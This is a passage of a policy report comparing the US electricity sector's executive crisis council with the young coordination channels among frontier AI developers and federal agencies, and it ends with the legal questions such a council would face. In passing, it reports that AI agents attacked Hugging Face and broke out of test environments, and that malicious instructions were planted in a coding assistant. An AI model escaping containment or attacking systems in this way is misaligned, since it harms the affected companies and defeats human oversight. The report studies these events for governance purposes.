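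The council had been in its present form for twelve years and should have had this connection working well by then. The regional grid operators, several of which are also reliability coordinators, no longer have a reserved seat. But the head of Ontario's grid operator is a member, and no public evidence shows that the loss of the seat caused the problem.

Communication had also been a problem in 2023. Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk* reported that the tabletop exercise that year led to recommendations on backup voice and data links and on coordination between governments and industry. The participants met again in March 2024 and agreed on the recommendations. The council has a working group with DOE and the industry's research institute on resilient communications, which it still called a top priority in April 2026.

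Some gaps do recur, at least in broad terms. This is not necessarily a failure, because an exercise that found no gaps would be too easy, and its designers can always simulate another communications failure. Backup communications are expensive and take years to build. But a procedure for how the council and the control centers reach each other should cost little, so a 2025 finding that it needs work is harder to excuse.

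The confusion over drones is a different sort of gap because the industry can't close it alone. Federal aviation rules treat a drone like any other aircraft, so utilities are reluctant to interfere with one before it lands. Federal agencies also give varying guidance on which detection equipment is legal. Chief executives can usefully take this problem to senior officials. But EEI is also seeking policy changes that would let companies stop drones over their sites, so the council's work on this problem is hard to separate from its members' lobbying.

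The best-supported benefit of the exercises is that they give executives specific problems to work on. The transformer program and Cyber Mutual Assistance both came at least partly from the exercises. It is much harder to find out which recommendations companies and agencies have carried out, and the organizers of the exercises also write the reports on them.

### What the mandatory standards do

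The electricity industry has had mandatory cyber standards since 2008. Congress authorized them in 2005, after a blackout across the Northeast and Ontario in 2003. NERC writes the standards, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them, and NERC and regional bodies check that companies comply. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. In 2019 one company agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations.

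Each company sorts the computer systems that run its part of the bulk power system into high, medium and low impact, based on how much harm their loss or misuse could do to the grid. Stricter rules apply to the higher categories. A company must control access to those systems, train its staff, prepare for recovery and report serious incidents. It must also check for new security updates at least every 35 days, then install them or write a plan for reducing the risk within another 35 days. A company can therefore comply while a known flaw stays open for more than two months, which looks uncomfortably long now that AI models can find flaws in large numbers.

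The rules also change slowly, whereas the council can arrange a call in a day. A supply-chain standard took effect in October 2020, months after the hackers sent out the malicious SolarWinds update. In January 2022 the commission, citing that attack, proposed that companies also watch for intruders inside their networks. It ordered a standard a year later and approved the first version in June 2025. NERC had a revised version up for adoption in June 2026, along with a new version of its physical security standard. According to Texas RE (2026), which oversees compliance in Texas, a project with a 2022 number to revise the threshold for reporting cyber incidents was only at its initial ballot in September 2026.

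The other weakness is coverage. GAO warned in 2019 that the commission had not fully considered a coordinated attack on many smaller sites, each below the threshold for the stricter rules. In 2021, GAO found that DOE's plans did not fully address risks to local distribution systems, which are mostly outside NERC's standards. Littleton's utility was a small local distributor, so few of those standards probably applied to it.

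It isn't possible to measure how much of the sector's security comes from the council and how much from the mandatory standards, but one can consider what would happen without each. If the council disappeared, the standards, audits and threat warnings would remain, and companies would still have to protect their most important systems. They would lose the executives' part of GridEx and a quick route to senior officials. If the standards disappeared, the council could still ask companies to spend money on security, but a company could refuse in order to save money. Many large utilities would protect themselves anyway. The pipeline industry's experience before the Colonial Pipeline attack suggests that officials would not have trusted all of them to do so, though pipelines and grids differ in many ways.

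The voluntary exercises and the mandatory standards also support each other. Utilities can use GridEx to meet some of the standards' testing requirements, according to MRO, so the standards account for part of the turnout. Executives who have taken part in a simulated attack may also be more willing to pay for security beyond what the standards require. For large plants and high-voltage lines, the standards probably matter more than the exercises. Neither gives small distributors much protection.

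### Why the lack of a cyber blackout proves little

No cyberattack is publicly known to have caused a blackout in the United States. Ball told Congress that this was still true in December 2025, and Fitzsimmons said in March 2026 that the country had avoided a large-scale breach of the grid. The absence of any known blackout from a cyberattack seems to have continued through December 2026, and reports on utilities' defenses that November treated such an attack as a future danger. Hackers have caused smaller disruptions, such as a 2019 attack that briefly interrupted operators' view of some wind and solar sites in the western states but did not cut customers' power.

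This record is weak evidence that the council has been effective. France, Germany and Japan, which the council does not cover, have not had a confirmed blackout from a cyberattack either. Causing a widespread outage is difficult because an attacker has to understand the equipment as well as get into the network, and operators can often restore power by hand. Criminals usually want money, which they can get without causing an outage. Foreign governments have to consider how the United States would retaliate.

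The record is weak evidence of whether the council reduces the risk of a cyber blackout, as a rough calculation with made-up numbers shows. Suppose the chance of a blackout each year is 2 percent without the council and 1 percent with it. The chance of 13 years without a blackout is then about 77 percent without the council and 88 percent with it. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the council halves the risk or has no effect should be only about 53 percent confident that it halves the risk after 13 years without a blackout.

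If the yearly risk were 10 percent without the council and 5 percent with it, the same quiet years would raise their estimate to about 67 percent. The quiet years are therefore stronger evidence for the council if one thinks attacks were very likely, but they still don't separate its effect from that of the mandatory standards, better equipment or federal intelligence work over the same period.

Volt Typhoon weakens the inference further. A group that wants to keep its access for a war has strong reason to leave the power on until then, so years without an outage are a poor guide to how the grid would perform in a war.

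## What crisis coordination do frontier AI developers have now?

Frontier AI developers coordinate with each other and with the US government, but they have no standing body of chief executives and no published procedure for an emergency that affects several of them. Staff at rival companies tell each other about security flaws and dangerous capabilities. Engineers from government and industry sort through software flaws together. In September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, and a federal task force has since met with their representatives.

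Three of the five arrangements below are less than six months old, and the people who run them have published little about how they work. Some may have emergency procedures that outsiders haven't seen.

### What the companies tell each other

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, is the main channel between the developers themselves. Its executive director told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). xAI was not a member.

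In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about risks particular to frontier AI. It covers three categories, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could undermine a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards) or tampering with its training data.
- Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. Members may share the names of likely attackers and technical signs of an attack.
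- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. This category includes model autonomy.

Experts and lawyers from the Frontier Model Forum's member firms spent about a year working out what information the firms would share, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. There is no sign that chief executives take part in the sharing. In this respect, the Forum is more like the E-ISAC than the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council.

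The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols, and that this has helped them protect their models. Nobody outside the Forum seems to have checked these claims. The members' full agreement isn't public, as a commenter complained in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell whether a member faces any consequence for withholding information about a flaw.

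The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes incident reporting, in which a company informs an authority after the event, from incident response, in which the people affected contain the problem and recover from it in real time. A member whose model had escaped its control could warn the others under the 2025 information-sharing agreement, which covers model autonomy. But the agreement's published categories don't include helping another company contain a model.

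Contact between developers and the government can be even looser. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) described developers voluntarily briefing an agency on a new capability or threat, sometimes informally, and sharing whatever both sides found useful. It also called for clearer frameworks and protections for such sharing. A company might well pass on an important warning this way, but only if someone there decides to.

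### The federal testing center

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a small unit of the Commerce Department that tests advanced AI models, sometimes before release. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until autumn 2026. The name changed after Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

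The center deals with developers one at a time. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since the Biden administration, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In May 2026 the center announced that it would also work with Microsoft, Google and xAI, but White House officials told it to remove the announcement while they finished an executive order on AI.

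Developers cooperate with the center voluntarily. The center's staff can tell a company that a model looks dangerous but have no known power to stop its release. They also have no published role in responding to an incident, although they may know a model's abilities better than anyone else in government.

The center is poorly equipped for a larger role. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of the center's parent institute has been acting director since. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding.

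The center's independence is also in doubt. In June, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the center to stop publishing its assessments. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told the Associated Press that politics could then influence decisions on cybersecurity or biological weapons, and that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the industry.

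An unnamed White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which made it necessary to bring the center's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. In June, a White House spokeswoman had said that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was protecting the public while promoting innovation. In November, the White House did not respond to the Associated Press' specific questions about the center.

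The official has a point about crisis coordination. Test results are of little use in an emergency if they take days to reach someone who can act on them, and a center close to the White House might also get more money. But the official's answer doesn't address the worry about altered findings. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered findings, but it would be hard to tell now that the center has stopped publishing.

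### How the government restrained two companies in June 2026

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on June 2, directs officials to design a voluntary framework for testing models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The same section states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

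The government nevertheless held back two companies' models that month. It put export controls on Anthropic's Fable, the public version of its Mythos model, because officials feared foreign adversaries would use it to attack American companies and infrastructure, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). It later lifted the controls.

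Officials dealt with OpenAI less formally. SiliconANGLE reports that the White House told the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, describes a request to withhold the model temporarily and calls the two interventions a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme".

That description fits the effect on the two companies, though they were worse off than license applicants in one respect. Applicants can read the conditions they have to meet, but the companies had no final federal criteria to work from because the testing framework was not due until August.

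The episode shows that officials can influence a developer's most important commercial decisions without a council. An official can reach all of the few frontier developers with a handful of phone calls, which would be impractical with 3,200 electricity providers. The published accounts don't identify who contacted whom. A chief executive would naturally handle a request of this size, but we can't tell from this episode whether executives settle such matters faster than their staff do.

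Export controls probably gave the informal request more force, much as the Energy Secretary's emergency powers do in the electricity industry.

Dealing with companies separately also has drawbacks. Each company may get different terms, and its rivals can't be sure the same terms will apply to them. A private request to one developer also doesn't warn the others about whatever worried the officials. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reported that the approach looked haphazard enough to prompt widespread calls from the industry for more consistent regulation. In early August the government was preparing to show a draft of the framework to senior representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which suggests that officials also saw some value in consulting the companies together.

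### Gold Eagle

The June order also created Gold Eagle, the only channel where government and industry staff work together on security problems every day. The White House launched it on July 14 as a clearinghouse for software flaws. AI models can now find these flaws faster than companies can fix them.

The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Department jointly run Gold Eagle. AI developers, cybersecurity companies, utilities and banks can take part, but the White House has not named the participants. Anthropic was expected to join, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Cairncross said that developers of open-source AI models were involved but did not name them, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

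According to Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026), anyone who finds a flaw can report it, anonymously if they wish, through a website that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute runs. The website refers the flaw to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, where engineers from industry and government check it, decide how urgent it is and work on a fix. The website later publishes the flaw and the suggested remedy. Participants also tell each other what they are scanning so that they don't search the same code.

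Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. When it launched, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. A month later, Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the government's promises about it were overblown, although they expected it to help organizations decide what to fix first.

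If a new model exposed a flaw in software that hundreds of utilities use, Gold Eagle would be the obvious place to coordinate the repair. It would be much less useful if the emergency were the model itself, for example if someone had stolen it or it was attacking other companies' systems. Engineers could fix the flaws the model was exploiting, but they would have no authority over the developer and no published procedure for reaching its chief executive.

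### The White House accord

The White House accord is the only channel that the companies' most senior executives have joined in person. Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed it with Trump on September 29, 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for OpenAI.

The two-page accord describes four layers of control over frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

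1. Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, and tries to ensure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

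Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety. This agreement is the closest thing the AI industry has to a council, but the companies have not announced a schedule, a secretariat or a list of attendees.

The accord also mostly covers each company's internal practices. A company could carry out all four layers perfectly and still not know whom to call at a rival or an agency during an overnight emergency.

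El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that the signing took place at the end of a White House lunch that also covered the industry's growth and its wish for more data centers. Discussing these interests at the same event raises the same concern about commercial access as the trade associations' role in the electricity council.

### The AI task force

On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Reports from November and December refer instead to the administration's "AI task force", which is almost certainly the same body. In November, CNA named Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, as vice chair of the AI task force. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, lists him as one of the Super Intelligence Force's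 three vice chairs.

The other vice chairs are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the federal personnel office. The task force's members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who are at least as senior as the officials on the electricity council's calls. The venture capitalist David Sacks and the former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice are outside participants. The reported members include no chief executive of a frontier AI developer, so the companies attend as guests.

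The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its work includes outreach to AI companies and critical infrastructure providers. The Wall Street Journal wrote that the charter gives the task force 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The task force will also review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing law. The officials who spoke to the newspaper expected industry to remain the main manager of the risks.

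The task force can recommend a crisis procedure but does not appear to have one yet. If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, its report is due around February 1, 2027. The president can extend the work or hand it to an agency. If he does neither, the companies could lose their most senior regular contact in government soon after the report is due.

On November 12 the task force discussed how to encourage critical industries to report AI-powered cyberattacks, and how infrastructure companies could disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. CNA reported that Michael described progress on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information.

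Such standards would fill a gap. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face over the summer, developers disclosed other cases in which agents had broken out of their test environments. These disclosures often came weeks or months late, and sometimes only after outside researchers had found the cases. But a reporting standard mainly ensures that officials learn about incidents, and somebody still has to decide what the companies and agencies will do next.

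On December 3 the task force met representatives of the accord's six signatories, with SpaceX attending for xAI. CNA (2026) did not give the representatives' rank. According to the White House, the companies agreed to these deadlines:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for introducing controls that monitor models' alignment in critical areas and keep them from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
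| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check. An outsider can find out in January whether a company says it has hired an auditor, but not how good the auditor is. The wording on the board committees is weaker, and the White House announced no penalty for missing any of the deadlines. None of the four commitments concerns an emergency involving several companies.

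The December meeting did produce one thing resembling the electricity council's work, a joint public message. Officials and companies repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages, posed no "immediate and widespread threat". They agreed on this message without a council, but the matter was one they considered under control.

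### The AI channels beside the electricity council

| Channel | Who takes part | Rank | What it can decide | Crisis procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity council | Utilities, trade associations and federal agencies | Chief executives and senior officials, up to cabinet level | Nothing binding, though chief executives can commit their own companies | Playbook, emergency calls and regular exercises |
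| Frontier Model Forum | Six AI companies | Apparently experts and lawyers | What members share with each other | None published |
| CAISSI | Federal testers and individual developers | Mostly technical staff | Its own test findings | None published |
| Gold Eagle | Federal agencies, AI developers and infrastructure companies | Mostly engineers | Which software flaws to deal with first | A process for software flaws only |
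| White House accord | Six companies and the president | Five chief executives and one company president | Voluntary commitments by each company | None known |
| AI task force | Federal officials and outside advisers, with companies as guests | Cabinet members and agency heads | Recommendations to the president | None published |

The Forum and the accord also cover different sets of companies. Of the eight companies involved, only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are in both. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but did not sign the accord, while xAI and Nvidia signed the accord but were not in the Forum in June. A warning sent through only one of the two would therefore miss at least two of the eight.

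As of early December 2026, the AI industry appears to have no equivalent of four parts of the electricity industry's crisis coordination. The most important is a standing body of executives. The accord's signatories could become one if they attended the regular meetings themselves, but so far the companies have promised only to hold the meetings.

The developers also lack a shared playbook for their leaders. In January 2025, the federal cybersecurity agency published a voluntary *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* to help companies share information about attacks on AI systems and flaws in them. It is a useful start, but it is mainly for security staff and predates the accord, the task force and Gold Eagle. It does not specify which chief executives and officials would join a call, or who would arrange one.

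The agency prepared that playbook partly through two tabletop exercises with AI companies in 2024, so the industry has some experience of practicing together. Frontier developers have no known program of regular joint exercises, and none in which their chief executives rehearse decisions with cabinet officials, as utility leaders do at GridEx.

Frontier AI developers have no known agreement to lend each other staff either. Gold Eagle's mixed team of engineers comes closest, but its members work on flaws in other people's software. If one developer lost control of a model and needed experts from another, the two companies would apparently have to negotiate confidentiality, access and payment during the emergency. Cyber Mutual Assistance members have at least signed the non-disclosure agreement beforehand.

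## What legal footing does such a council need, and could AI developers get it?

AI chief executives can already meet each other and willing officials without special permission. Legal problems arise when they plan together as the electricity council does. The government may have to open the meetings to the public, antitrust law limits what rivals can agree on, and documents a company gives an agency may later become public.

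AI developers could probably solve the open-meeting problem quickly, because the Department of Homeland Security already has a framework for exempt councils. Antitrust is a harder problem, because the main law that protects companies when they share cyber threat information was due to expire on December 11, 2026, and it would not cover an agreement to hold back a dangerous model.

### Meeting officials in private

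The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when an agency sets up or uses a group that includes outsiders to get collective advice. The agency normally has to announce the group's meetings, open them to the public, keep records and balance the membership. Those rules would defeat the purpose of a meeting about which substations an attacker is most likely to hit.

Under the act, officials can exchange facts with a group, or ask each person in it for individual advice, without creating an advisory committee. The council's crisis calls therefore probably never needed an exemption, since a chief executive who tells the Energy Secretary that repair trucks are stuck at a state border is passing on a fact. Planning between emergencies is more of a problem, because executives and agencies often want to agree on joint recommendations.

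From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) covered that planning for all the sectors. Homeland Security set it up under a law that lets the secretary exempt advisory committees from the 1972 act. A former official of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency explains in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration* that this let industry and government meet privately at short notice and choose members for their expertise. The exemption did not protect records from the Freedom of Information Act, although many people thought it did.

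Kristi Noem, then Homeland Security Secretary, ended CIPAC in March 2025. Smart Cities Dive reported that the administration offered little explanation beyond vague statements that CIPAC was not flexible enough. Several industry representatives said their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive issues with the government. The oil and gas industry stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute.

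There seems to be no public account of what, if anything, the electricity council stopped doing. It kept at least some contact with the government, since the executive session of GridEx went ahead that November. DOE also had its own center for analyzing energy threats, and under federal law the Energy Secretary was still supposed to consult the council in a grid security emergency. The council may have stopped making joint recommendations and kept the meetings held only to exchange information, as a cautious lawyer would have advised.

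### ANCHOR-CI and the choice of members

On July 1, 2026, Homeland Security replaced CIPAC with the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). The secretary exempted it from the 1972 act, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. It has four types of council:

- sector councils, which continue the old sector coordinating councils and their government counterparts
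- cross-sector councils, for threats and dependencies that affect several sectors
- industry councils, for industries that span several sectors
- regional councils, for risks in one part of the country.

ANCHOR-CI lasts two years, and the department can renew it any number of times. Two-year terms are normal for bodies under this law. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022) set the same renewable term for a board that reviewed major hacks. An official at the water industry's information-sharing center told Smart Cities Dive that the limited terms were a concern, but the greater danger is that a future secretary ends ANCHOR-CI early, as Noem did with CIPAC.

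The bigger change is that industries no longer choose their own representatives, as they did under CIPAC. The agency that leads a sector can recommend members, but the director of the cybersecurity agency makes the final decision and can remove them.

FDD argues for this mainly because the director can bring people together quickly, without waiting for an industry to reach consensus. The director can also include the companies whose failure would do the most damage. The former official recalled that membership of the old councils could stagnate and that newcomers faced barriers. Both problems would matter in AI, where an important company may be only a few years old.

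The case against letting the agency choose members is that they speak for an industry only if the industry accepts them. The electricity associations appoint people who can pass a request to thousands of utilities and expect an answer. An expert the agency picked might understand the problem just as well but lack those connections. Members may also hesitate to criticize an agency that can remove them. AI developers have some reason to worry about this, since the administration restricted two companies' models in June before publishing any criteria.

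FDD wants the agency to let sectors nominate representatives and to explain its decisions. That would keep most of the speed, especially if the agency had to respond to nominations within a few days.

It isn't clear how much legal protection ANCHOR-CI gives. FDD says it preserves CIPAC's protections, while Smart Cities Dive reported that it lacks CIPAC's "liability protections". The two may be using "protections" to mean different things. ANCHOR-CI keeps the exemption from open-meeting rules, but that exemption does not stop anyone from suing a company over what it shared. Much of the protection that companies remember having under CIPAC probably came from other laws that applied at the same time.

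### What rivals can agree on

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Utilities rarely compete with each other, so they had less to fear from this law than AI developers do, but they still got official reassurance. In 2000 the Justice Department told the electricity industry's research institute that it did not intend to challenge a plan to exchange cybersecurity information. In 2014 the department and the Federal Trade Commission jointly said that properly designed sharing of this kind was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

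Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Its antitrust exemption also applies to help with preventing, investigating or mitigating a cyber threat, so it seems to cover lending experts under Cyber Mutual Assistance. It does not allow companies to fix prices, divide up customers, organize boycotts or exchange plans for future competition.

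For AI developers, the answer depends largely on what they want to do together. No court has ruled on the cases below, so the answers are based only on a reading of the act and ordinary antitrust law.

| What developers might do | Does the 2015 act cover it? | Antitrust risk without the act |
|---|---|---|
| Share technical signs of an attack on their models | Yes | Low |
| Lend engineers to stop a model that is breaking into other companies' systems | Probably | Low |
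| Warn each other that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon | Probably not | Low, if they leave out business plans |
| Agree that none of them will release such a model for three months | No | High |

A joint pause is legally risky because it is an agreement among competitors to keep a product off the market. Good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that such bidding would endanger public safety. An official's encouragement is not a reliable defense either. In 1940 the Court held that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had known of it and tacitly approved.

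Each developer can lawfully decide to pause on its own, and an official can ask each one separately. The White House's separate dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI in June avoided this problem, but it would arise if five chief executives promised each other on a council call to wait.

### Did Congress renew the 2015 act?

By early December 2026, Congress had not renewed the act long term. Its original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025, and since then the protections have depended on short-term funding bills. The law has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A stopgap in September moved the expiry date to December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

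The House put an extension of the cyber-threat sharing law through 2035 into its annual defense bill, along with a legal definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In November, 35 business associations urged congressional leaders to keep the extension. They included all three of the electricity council's main associations, according to Riley's *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*.

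The Senate had not begun debating its own version of the bill when the associations wrote. In early December some lawmakers feared the defense bill would fail for the first time in decades, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reported that Congress had no deal on another stopgap either. Both disputes were largely about the war with Iran, so the act could lapse again for reasons unrelated to cybersecurity.

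The act also faces opposition from Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He told Roll Call he would support a long-term renewal only with an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, which should make renewal easier.

Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that share cyber threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in information sharing, but that the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share. That is a bigger problem for AI developers than for utilities, which have been sharing for years and know what their lawyers will accept.

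Daniel also thought the act's definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should update them. His example was distillation, in which someone queries a company's model many times and uses the answers to train a copy.

### Keeping secrets

Utilities also have an industry-specific protection under the Federal Power Act. The government can designate sensitive grid details as critical electric infrastructure information, which is exempt from public records requests. The 2015 act has a similar exemption for cyber threat indicators that companies share with the government.

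AI developers have no equivalent protection for details of a model's dangerous abilities or a failed safeguard. They could ask Homeland Security to accept such details under a 2002 law that protects information about critical infrastructure. That law does not necessarily require AI to be a sector of its own. The Freedom of Information Act also exempts confidential commercial information. These protections may well keep documents from reporters and competitors, but they do not reliably keep them from Congress, and a company would have to argue for the protections during an emergency.

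### What companies can do without the government

The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure shows how far companies can get on their own. JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T, Berkshire Hathaway Energy and others launched it in February 2026. *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026) reports that some operators of essential services were losing faith in the federal government's willingness and ability to help them. The alliance's biggest goal is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis.

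The alliance's members include American Electric Power and Southern Company, whose chief executives also sit on the electricity council. T&D World reports that the members compare experience, look for shared weaknesses and work out which sectors depend on which. They don't need a federal charter for this, because the 1972 act restricts groups that an agency sets up or uses. The alliance can also write its own crisis plan and send it to any official, since private groups are free to lobby.

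The alliance would have more trouble if an agency began to rely on it for regular collective advice in closed meetings, since someone could then argue that it had become an advisory committee. It can't grant its members immunity from antitrust suits. It also can't keep documents secret once they are in an agency's files, unless an exemption applies. The alliance signed the November letter asking Congress to renew the 2015 act, which suggests its members don't regard organizing privately as a substitute for legal protection.

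The signatories of the White House accord could form a similar body within weeks. They could hold exercises, keep a list of emergency contacts and sign non-disclosure agreements in advance. Because they compete directly, they would need to take more legal care than the alliance, whose members are mostly in different businesses.

### Making AI a sector of its own

The president could designate AI as the 17th critical infrastructure sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed this in *The Invisible Backbone* in August 2026. The proposed sector would include model developers, data centers, chipmakers and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. Designation would give them a lead agency, a place in national risk planning and, where the law allows, intelligence on threats to AI.

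It would also bring reporting duties. A federal law will require covered companies in critical sectors to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to Mondaq's *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules*. The final rules were due in fall 2026.

The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposed a narrower sector for AI data centers. Such a sector would help deal with attacks on buildings and power supplies, but it would not necessarily include the people who decide what a model can do.

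The cybersecurity agency's framework has four tests for a new sector, one of which is whether its parts provide common functions. Frontier developers do, but half a dozen companies would be an unusually small sector, and adding chipmakers and data centers would leave the members with less in common. The energy sector's approach, a separate council for one subsector, would suit AI better than a single council for everyone.

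Another test is whether disruption would be debilitating. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2024 survey in which 64 percent of federal employees said they used AI several times a week or daily. This is weak evidence, since people can use a tool every day and still manage without it. In a better example from July 2025, an attacker slipped malicious instructions into an Amazon coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error kept the instructions from running. One compromised product could clearly reach many organizations at once.

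The legal definition of critical infrastructure doesn't fit AI well because it concerns the loss or destruction of a system, while a developer's worst emergency may be someone using a stolen model that still works. Officials could nonetheless read the definition broadly, since dams and chemical plants are in critical sectors partly because of the harm they can cause.

One test is whether existing arrangements fail to manage the risk. AI probably passes it, because most of the federal arrangements are new and voluntary. The remaining test is whether the sector would gain from coordination, which depends on the lead agency having enough staff. Daniel said the cybersecurity agency was already sending fewer alerts because of lower staffing and funding.

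President Biden's 2024 review of the sectors suggests that a new one may be hard to get. He declined to add space systems or the bioeconomy, which uses biological materials and technology to make products such as drugs and fuels. Senior officials said that the bioeconomy's risks were "not unique enough", and that a separate space sector didn't make sense because space was already part of so many others.

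Americans for Responsible Innovation answers the bioeconomy precedent well by pointing out that AI has some unusual risks, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and the poisoning of its training data. Its answer on space is weaker. It argues that space already had regulators while AI has none of comparable reach, but the officials said they refused space because it was spread across other sectors. The group's own case for AI is that it is "interwoven with public and private services", which is close to the officials' reason.

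A designation would also need agreement on a lead agency. In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, former Homeland Security official Matt Hayden said he expected a turf war. He said the effort to designate space had been "as complicated as trying to find an owner" because every agency had to agree on who was in charge. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal, favors the cybersecurity agency, but Commerce and Treasury have been more prominent in AI policy under Trump. Officials had already fought in May over which part of government should test advanced models, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

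Bob Kolasky, who used to run the cybersecurity agency's risk management center, expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to become critical infrastructure eventually. But he questions what they would gain if the government simply told a new sector to function like the others, because the existing 16 sectors are "all over the place". His objection is serious because the electricity council grew out of several years of work by chief executives and cabinet officials, and a presidential memorandum can't create the relationships they built.

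### Faster routes, and a slower one

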